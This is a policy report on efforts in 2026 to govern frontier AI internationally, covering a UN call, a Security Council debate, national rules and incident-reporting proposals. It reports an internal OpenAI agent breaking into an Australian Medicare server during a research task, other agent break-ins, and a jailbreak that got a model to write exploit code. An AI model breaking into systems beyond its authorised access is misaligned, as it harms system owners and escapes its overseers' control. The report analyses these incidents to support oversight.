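The most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The wording leaves nearly all the difficult choices open. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only publishing methods for national testers to use. The leaders name no threshold and don't explain what states should do once they meet.

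Even a meeting could be useful if it happened quickly. Suppose downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months, and a company discovers that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If outside evaluators take a month to confirm this and governments take another month to meet, four months remain before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Governments could use that time to warn laboratories that sell DNA or to agree on a rule about releasing weights, though four months would probably be too short to negotiate the rule from scratch.

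The General Assembly could create a body to call such meetings and write non-binding standards, just as it created the Scientific Panel. But giving that body the right to inspect developers, the part of the proposal that matters most for frontier AI, would need a treaty.

### Who signed

Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. The official list of 21 September names the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day. Another country may have joined by then, since the call remained open, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

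The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at launch. None of the twenty signatories has a company at the frontier, although Canada's Cohere and the United Arab Emirates' G42 develop large models. The signatories were therefore mainly asking for restraint from other countries' companies, which is much easier than restraining their own, so the list is weak evidence of what these governments would sacrifice for safety. They still had reason to ask, because an accident can harm people in countries without frontier developers, as Australia had learned.

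The signatories also include countries from outside the West, among them Kazakhstan and Kenya, which had joined China's world AI organisation that summer. Of the three 2023 proponents of a new organisation, only Spain had its leader sign at launch. The other two, South Korea and the Holy See, are not on the list.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, called the meeting. The Council had discussed AI before, first under Britain's presidency in July 2023 and again under the United States' in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea hosted another debate in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

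France had to explain why this was a matter for a body responsible for peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France's main argument was that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber security, biology and chemistry that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Barrot also pointed to the summer's accidents. He wrote that models acting outside the limits their designers intended were a real threat, and that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every case.

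The argument from expertise is the stronger of the two. The theft of one company's test answers by another company's software is a serious crime or accident, but it hardly threatens peace between states, whereas help with a biological weapon clearly could. An accident could also become a matter for the Council if a government mistook it for a foreign attack.

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, is a precedent for going beyond discussion. It requires every state to have laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could similarly order all states to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, and the order would be legally binding without any state having to ratify a treaty. The permanent members might accept this more easily than limits on their own developers, because none of them wants terrorists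 to have such weapons. Such an order would do little about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

The Stimson Center's earlier analysis, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, suggests that interested members could monitor AI's effects on security "without wading into the politics of jurisdiction". The September meeting roughly fits that description, since members could hear evidence and state their positions without first agreeing on what the Council could order.

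Among the speakers from industry, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. Strictly applied, that standard would stop some projects before training began, which goes further than the Norwegian and Finnish call.

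Delangue was more worried about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful AI. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, and argued for more open-source tools. He also criticised describing AI with science-fiction imagery, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the technology to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

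OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face each had a commercial interest in the outcome. Strict standards can burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Hugging Face benefits when more developers share their models. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as marketing, but said that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition kept them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

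That is only partly fair, because a company that slowed down alone could not be sure its rivals would follow. Bengio also called for licences for frontier AI, although the Panel he co-chairs has a rule against recommending policies. A government that distrusts the Panel may not care whether he was speaking for himself.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents, and Delangue wanted global standards for disclosing them. The twenty governments had asked for much the same thing two days before. Incident reporting is therefore probably the easiest part of the call to put into practice. It also places little burden on developers, because they can report an accident without giving up their most capable models.

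Michael Kratsios, responding for the United States, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that worries about control did not justify pausing development or creating a new governance structure, and that the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits. His position had hardly changed since he addressed the Council in 2025, despite the Hugging Face break-in since then. Norway and Finland had asked for tests and standards and had not mentioned a pause, so his argument against pausing does not address their call.

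China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and hoped for an early global framework with broad support. He also called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech. Both would fit well with shared incident reporting. But he insisted that every country could choose its own AI technology, and he attacked exclusive "cliques" that force others to take sides. As in 2023, China's position allowed for a large UN role but left little room for inspectors.

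Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but said each state should decide on its own controls. Xinhua reported that he wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would let any participating government block an agreement. The United States, which has little else in common with Russia on AI, would also leave the decisions to individual states.

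Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the companies themselves were warning that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He therefore promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 is a better place than the G7 to discuss frontier AI because it includes both the United States and China, but it also works by consensus.

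Three of the Council's elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the call. Even with British and French support, they would have five votes, four short of the nine needed for a resolution, and the United States, Russia or China could veto it. The Council is therefore a very unpromising place to create an agency to oversee frontier AI, though it is useful for raising an alarm about the technology.

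### Whether the demand had become more specific

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the 2026 General Debate, about two-thirds. The UN contrasted this with five delegations in 2022, but 2023 is the fairer comparison for this report. At least 43 speakers raised AI that year, so the number roughly tripled in three years. Such counts depend on who is counting, and they treat a single sentence the same as a whole speech.

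Speakers mentioned AI more often, but not all had the same danger in mind. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine warned that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and said his country needed peace before then. Guterres warned of "killer robots". The UN's summary of the week listed control, accountability and fair access as the main concerns. These were already themes in 2023, so the higher count alone is weak evidence that governments had moved closer to an agreement.

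The call is better evidence. The table compares it with what the speakers of 2023 had asked for.

| Question | General Debate, 2023 | Norwegian and Finnish call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should test frontier models? | A British taskforce, with companies' consent | Independent evaluators, with compulsory tests |
| Should states share reports of accidents? | No specific request | Yes, for serious incidents |
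| What would trigger international action? | Nothing specified | A model crossing a capability threshold, still undefined |
| Should there be a new institution? | Three speakers wanted one, for different purposes | Twenty countries want to explore one, for shared purposes |
| Who would verify compliance? | No international proposal | The institution would "enable" verification |
| What penalty would a violator face? | None proposed | None proposed |

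The demand had become more common and more specific. A group of governments had now called for an institution to address the danger of losing control of AI, which the leaders who feared it most had not done in 2023, and could name some of its functions. But the call is vague about any function that would require governments to spend money, share secrets or give up control over their companies. It includes no budget, deadline or draft treaty, and the twenty countries are only about a tenth of the UN's members.

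### October to early December 2026

President Emmanuel Macron followed with a Paris Call for AI Safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed by 10 November, promising mechanisms to shut down their systems. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the 2025 campaign for red lines, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement. Shutdown mechanisms are worth having, but after Seoul there is good reason to ask who will check that they work and who can order a company to use them.

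On 23 November a special summit on AI safety closed in Bridgetown, Barbados. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua doesn't name the initiative, but its description closely fits the Norwegian and Finnish call. The summit's own appeal was mainly for investment in AI capacity in the global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power for poorer countries to share. Mottley, who hosted the summit, had told the General Assembly in 2023 that many people had more immediate concerns than AI.

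At the summit, Guterres asked for a global risk framework within a year. He said countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted governments to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, as airlines and their regulators do. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework needed "credible and independent oversight" and that accountability must extend to the companies that build the systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

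States took about a year to agree on the details of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so a year could be enough for a non-binding text. A treaty with inspections would take far longer, judging by the Council of Europe's experience. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

### What countries without frontier developers can do themselves

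The signatories do not need to wait for the United States and China to agree. They have customers, testers, some essential suppliers and enough money to build models together, although each of these gives them less power than it first appears to.

The signatory countries' simplest form of leverage is access to their markets. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $6 billion a year there, and the countries require an independent test that takes two months. Waiting would cost the developer about $1 billion, while staying out would cost $6 billion every year, so it has a strong reason to submit the model for testing. A small country acting alone could not count on this, because a company might skip its market. The European Commission's support is therefore valuable, although the Commission would still need the EU's governments and parliament to agree to any new law.

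However, the developer could sell the model elsewhere during those two months, and someone abroad could use it to attack a hospital in a signatory country. The rule would also not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as those being tested when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The American government might also respond with tariffs, and the group would probably back down if these cost it more than it thought the tests were worth.

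Testing capacity would make a market rule more credible. Five of the ten members of the network of safety institutes supported the call, namely Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. If each of the twenty countries contributed ten specialists, they would have a team of 200, and a company could take one set of tests instead of twenty. The team could examine downloadable models without permission, but would need the developer's cooperation to examine unreleased ones. The best way to get that cooperation would be to make access a condition of sale.

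Some signatories also have a strong position in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and German firms supply the machines' optics and lasers. In principle, the Dutch and German governments could demand safety rules in return for new machines. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have, so withholding new ones would take years to have its full effect. It would also affect Taiwan's TSMC before any AI developer.

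The greater obstacle is political. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group set up to keep such supplies flowing, and most European countries rely on the United States for defence. A Dutch government would take a very large risk by using ASML to force American companies to accept inspections. The country's position is more useful as a reason to include it in any agreement on chips than as a threat it could carry out alone.

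Researchers at Oxford have proposed a blueprint for middle-sized economies to develop advanced AI by pooling their computing power and talent. The table gives a rough estimate of what twenty countries would need, based on the trends in training compute described earlier. It assumes a training run of 87 days on H100 chips at $30,000 each, and leaves out buildings, electricity, salaries and failed experiments.

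| Aim | Training compute | Chips | Cost of chips | Share per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the largest runs of 2026 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | $3 billion | $150 million |
| Match the largest runs of 2028 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 million | $37 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Reach 2026 performance in 2028 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | $300 million | $15 million |

Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the real cost of keeping up would rise more slowly than this. Even so, only the richest of the twenty countries could comfortably afford to keep pace, though most could afford to be two years behind. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. A team as large as the one behind Google DeepMind's Gemini models would need about 63 people from each country, and many of the best candidates already work for American companies that pay extremely well.

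A joint model two years behind the frontier would be cheap to build but may not achieve much, because governments can already download free models that are only months behind. The case for a joint model therefore rests on trust and on needs that foreign companies neglect, such as smaller languages. Hugging Face's experience also supports it. When the company was under attack, it had to use a Chinese model because American ones were too restricted. A country that depends entirely on foreign models cannot be sure they will be available, or free of such restrictions, in an emergency.

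Trying to reach the frontier would give the group much more influence, but it raises harder objections. The project would need chips designed by American companies, so the US government could delay or stop it with export controls. Twenty governments would have to agree on where to put the data centre, who could use the model and what to do if tests showed it was dangerous. The project would also add a competitor to the race, and the United States or China might take more risks to stay ahead if they believed it was catching up.

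Supporters can answer that a publicly owned project could accept outside evaluators from its first training run and publish reports of its accidents. This would show whether the tests that the signatories want other developers to take are practical. But the group could learn much of this for far less money by testing existing models together, without having to compete with companies that are already well ahead.

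## Whether global, regional and national rules can work together

Some of what Norway, Finland and their co-signatories asked for in September 2026 already exists in national and regional law. A frontier developer in California has to deal with federal, state and European rules, and would also have to follow Chinese rules if it sold in China. Together, these rules might serve some of the functions of the international oversight body that states have not created.

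To protect people, global, regional and national rules together have to cover every major developer, because a developer outside them can release a capability that the others are withholding. The rules have to be compatible enough that a company can comply with them using largely the same tests and reports. News of a danger has to reach the people it threatens, including those in other countries. Some authority also has to be able to stop or punish a developer that refuses to comply.

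### One American model under six sets of rules

Suppose a company in San Francisco with annual revenue of $40 billion has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to sell it worldwide. The table shows whom it would have to notify under the rules in place in December 2026.

| Rules | Who hears from the company | What and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, if the company agrees | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | None |
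| US export controls | Commerce Department | A licence application before foreigners get access, if the department controls the model | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Auditors that the company hires | Whether its systems work as intended | None |
| California's frontier law | The public and the state's emergency office | A safety framework, a report on each new model by its release, and serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | Up to $1 million per violation |
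| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and serious incidents "without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules | The internet regulator | A security assessment and a filing on the algorithm before the public can use the service | Fines, suspension or blocking |

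The company would find the federal rules the hardest to follow, because the government has not published the details. The White House order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government early access and help it choose the trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

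In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the procedures and definitions were still secret. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not released it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments. If it could not, British or Australian testers might have to wait for the US government's permission.

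The company might also send its model to CAISI, the American safety institute, which has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new framework would connect to those tests or operate separately.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

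Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is slightly unfair, because the auditors are supposed to be independent, but each company hires its own and nobody can penalise a company for ignoring its auditors. The agreement could become stronger, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to hire auditors and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

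California's AI law took effect in January 2026. Its full duties apply to developers that have revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Unusually, the law also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. The developer must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks it has found from internal use.

The maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of the San Francisco company's revenue. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so the same event could have different reporting deadlines in the two states. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to act against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In 2026, *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, warned developers that their risks under state law "remain elevated".

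The model is thirty times over the threshold for systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act. The company must therefore test it, including by deliberately attacking it, and must reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. Most leading American developers have signed the code, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

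These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand information, examine a model and order a company to withdraw it. The maximum fine for the San Francisco company would be $1.2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. Of these authorities, only the EU has both published frontier rules and a penalty large enough to matter to a large developer.

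In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Tanner and colleagues report that it delays the duties on high-risk uses by 16 months, moving the main date from August 2026 to December 2027. A hospital or employer that builds the model into a high-risk system therefore has more time to comply, but the delay does not suspend the developer's own duties.

Since August 2023, China has had special rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment first. The standard for that assessment lists 31 risks, mostly about content, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A separate, non-binding framework covers loss of control over AI. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens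 can use. That is broadly right for services offered to the public, but the rules exempt research and internal use.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so in practice "worldwide" sales would probably exclude it. China's rules therefore do little to restrain an American developer, just as California's do little to restrain a Chinese one.

The thresholds are poorly aligned. A smaller model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would come under Europe's strictest duties but not California's law. Whether it counted as a covered model in Washington would depend on its score in a secret test. Tech Policy Press argues that any such threshold should serve only as an initial screen, backed by tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and a power to update the criteria.

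Even with better thresholds, none of these rules would clearly require a developer to warn the owner of a computer system in another country that one of the developer's agents has broken into it.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament in November.

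OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

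The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months later. The table divides up the delay.

| What was happening | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The Medicare agency had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

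OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August and may have noticed it slightly earlier, so the first two figures are approximate. The company then sent its warning to an email address where the public reports security flaws. Staff did not see it for almost 36 hours and needed four more days to confirm the flaw. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the same international network as CAISI, also waited nine days to hear about the email.

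A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day limit would have moved that to 17 August, still almost two months after the breach. OpenAI found the case only by looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to monitor internal agents while they work would have dealt with the longest part of the delay.

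The existing deadlines probably did not apply. California's law covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The EU's law mainly covers models on the European market, but this was an internal agent that broke into a computer in Australia. The June executive order tells US prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but US computer crime law generally requires intent, and nobody seems to have told this agent to break in.

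OpenAI therefore chose when to warn Australia, whom to tell and what to say. A country should not have to depend on a foreign company's goodwill to learn that someone has entered its systems, even though OpenAI volunteered the information and offered a briefing, and Australian officials were slow to pass on the warning. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the case in a UN speech and complained to Sam Altman, and three other government systems may also have been affected.

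Australia may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. After the summer's accidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said the United States needed mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate and more information about how companies use their models internally. Information about internal use would have been the most useful of the three in the Medicare case.

### The withdrawal of two models

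The US government acted much faster when it was worried about its own security. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who were repairing software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

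A report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards prompted the order. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order took away an ability that people could still get from a Chinese developer.

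On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often than before. The episode improved security modestly but disrupted users considerably, and a request to fix the filter might have achieved the same improvement.

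That month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as vetted. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's models cannot freely refuse a request. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, and Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so neither independently confirms the other. But the centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

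The Commerce Department did not need a permit scheme to remove two models in one evening, though Just Security, an American legal journal, may be right that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the harsher judgement that the result was an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and perhaps a way to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration over military uses of its models.

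"Licensing" fairly describes the practical effect, since two leading developers could not sell a finished model until officials agreed. But unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no published criteria or right of appeal, so nobody outside the government can tell whether an order is motivated by safety, trade or revenge.

The withdrawal also showed that American export controls favour American organisations, which were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had negotiated access only days before the withdrawal, and that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials saw the danger of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *Tech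 titans caution G7* (2026).

European law offered no remedy because the Commission cannot stop the American government from removing a useful model from the European market. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model that is dangerous.

| | Medicare breach | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted first | OpenAI, voluntarily | US Commerce Department |
| How soon | 83 days after the breach | 3 days after release |
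| What was missing | A duty to monitor internal agents and warn victims abroad | Published criteria, and a duty to consult allies |
| Whom the response served | Mainly OpenAI, which controlled the timing | The US government, then American users, then everyone else |

### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to compare a single international body with a fragmented system. They found that a central body can have more political weight, makes it easier to coordinate policies and spares small countries from having to follow many separate sets of talks. But it is slow to create and hard to change, and it may have to choose between wide membership and demanding rules. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation,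 but that a badly designed one could be worse because states would be stuck with it.

The evidence since then mostly suggests that separate authorities act faster. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while the Council of Europe's treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs after two years. A central body that already existed and had the power to act might respond quickly in an emergency. But it would need its members' permission to change its rules, and a threshold that was sensible when they agreed on it could be out of date by the time they revised it.

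Separate authorities make it easier for governments and companies to forum shop, or take an issue wherever they expect the best result. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN agency to the world trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules.

Governments face a similar choice of forums for AI. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman asked for an international forum on testing standards, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly wanted a coalition led by the United States. Amodei's version would have excluded China from the trade in chips. China has its own organisation in Shanghai. A central body would reduce this problem only if the main powers joined it and stopped using the alternatives, and neither the United States nor China has shown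 any wish to do so.

Both arrangements are open to capture, in which an industry or a government gets a regulator to serve its own interests. One global regulator would be an attractive target because whoever controlled it would have influence everywhere. With many regulators, a company has to persuade more people, but it may need only one country with lax rules to base itself in. The White House Accord shows another route to capture, since the companies helped write commitments that leave them to hire their own auditors.

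The Center for American Progress and the James Madison Institute are on opposite sides of American politics, but both fear that a president who decides which models companies may release could use that power to demand control over the models' output. This is a good argument against giving any one office, national or international, an unchecked veto.

Resilience is the strongest argument for having several authorities. Suppose a testing body misses a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 5 per cent of the time. If four such bodies test each model independently, all four will miss a dangerous model only 0.8 per cent of the time, but at least one will wrongly block a safe model 19 per cent of the time.

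This protection is weaker in practice because the developer's home government can remove a model everywhere, as Anthropic's customers found, while a decision by European or Chinese regulators leaves it on sale elsewhere. The US government therefore has much more power over American models than other regulators do, and its mistakes can affect users worldwide.

Later writers have mostly defended a more organised version of the present system. Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), argue that great-power rivalry makes an ambitious new institution unlikely, and that governments should strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also expects several institutions to share the work. Both papers are probably right about what is feasible, but coordination would not have been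 enough in the Medicare case, where no authority had a duty to pass on information and no foreign official knew there was anything to coordinate.

Whether a single body is the best choice may depend on the function. A single body is most useful for passing on warnings, because a country under attack needs to find them in one place and in a shared format it can understand. It is least suitable for deciding whether companies may release a model, because no other body could correct its errors or abuses of power.

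### Recognising one another's tests

Governments could save time by accepting one another's test results. If five authorities each spend four weeks testing a new model, one after the other, the process takes 20 weeks, during which developers of downloadable models may nearly catch up. If the five agreed on one four-week test and then all studied the results during the same week, they would finish in five weeks.

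Since the 1980s, an OECD agreement has required member countries to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratories followed common methods and passed inspections. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Sharing test results while keeping decisions national would also suit AI well. Canada could accept a British measurement of how much a model helps a novice with biology and still set a stricter limit than Britain.

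The United States and the EU have promised to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, and the German Marshall Fund suggests building a transatlantic working group on frontier AI around it. Tests of how well models find and exploit software flaws would be a natural starting point. But the American threshold is classified, and European officials would find it hard to recognise the result of a test they are not allowed to read. The United States would have to share the method with allies or use a separate, unclassified test for mutual recognition.

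Mutual recognition between the United States and China would have to be much narrower. American officials have no reason to accept a Chinese assessment of whether a chatbot is politically acceptable, but the two countries could accept a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, provided that neither relied on the other's developers to run it.

If a shared test misses a danger, every country that relies on it will miss it too. Governments could keep some of the benefit of independent checks by having a second institute repeat a small part of each test with its own methods.

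### Agreeing on standards

Authorities cannot recognise each other's results until they measure the same things. After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
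- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A government using the scale might have asked for a fix and left the models online. But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so independent testers should do the scoring, and governments should decide which score justifies withdrawing a model.

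Technical agreement also needs political support. The G7 updated its reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention it, as Tanner and colleagues point out. A developer that answers the G7's questions still has to write separate documents for the EU and California. A common form, with extra pages where the laws differ, would be valuable. Governments could also agree on what "frontier model" and "serious incident" mean while keeping their own penalties.

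California's law already allows the state to let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. No such federal rule exists yet, because the White House has chosen voluntary measures. Other legislatures could copy the clause and extend it to foreign laws.

### Making access conditional

Standards need an incentive behind them, and the strongest one most countries can offer is access to their market. The EU's AI Act already uses this incentive, since it applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Other governments could accept proof of compliance with the Act instead of writing full laws of their own. They would get much of the protection with less work, but would depend on the European Commission to investigate breaches.

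The condition has to apply to Chinese as well as American developers, because a coalition of only American companies and their customers would leave out a large part of frontier AI development. The AI Act covers Chinese models that companies supply in Europe, but fines are hard to collect from a developer with no staff or assets there.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to regulate. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on them work only "at the right chokepoints". A market rule could apply to cloud companies that run such a model for customers and to businesses that sell products built on it, but it would not reach a criminal who runs a copy at home.

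Belfield also suggests that governments could stop developers from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips unless they submit to oversight. This would cover systems that a company never sells, such as the agent in the Medicare case. But only the country that hosts the data centre, or the countries that supply its chips, could impose this condition, so it would give the United States great power over developers and Australia almost none.

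### Reporting incidents across borders

Incident reporting needs the least agreement about how to regulate AI, and would have helped Australia most directly. It also has a good precedent in the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 and which took effect that October. A state that has an accident must promptly notify any country the radiation may reach, either directly or through the IAEA. Each member must also name a contact point that is always available.

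The nuclear convention is binding, yet governments agreed on it in months because it requires them to share information about an accident without making them change how they run their reactors. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. An AI version would also leave each country free to decide how to regulate its developers.

It would need one major addition. Developers hold most of the facts about AI incidents, so each member would have to require its own companies to monitor their agents, including internal ones, and to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system. The government would then warn the affected country's contact point, and the developer would send technical details so that the victim could repair the flaw.

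The definition should depend on what the agent did, not how much damage it caused. A rule covering only deaths, injuries or enormous losses would have missed the Medicare breach, as California's law apparently did. "Any successful entry without permission" would be a workable starting point, with a shorter deadline for hospitals, power grids and government systems.

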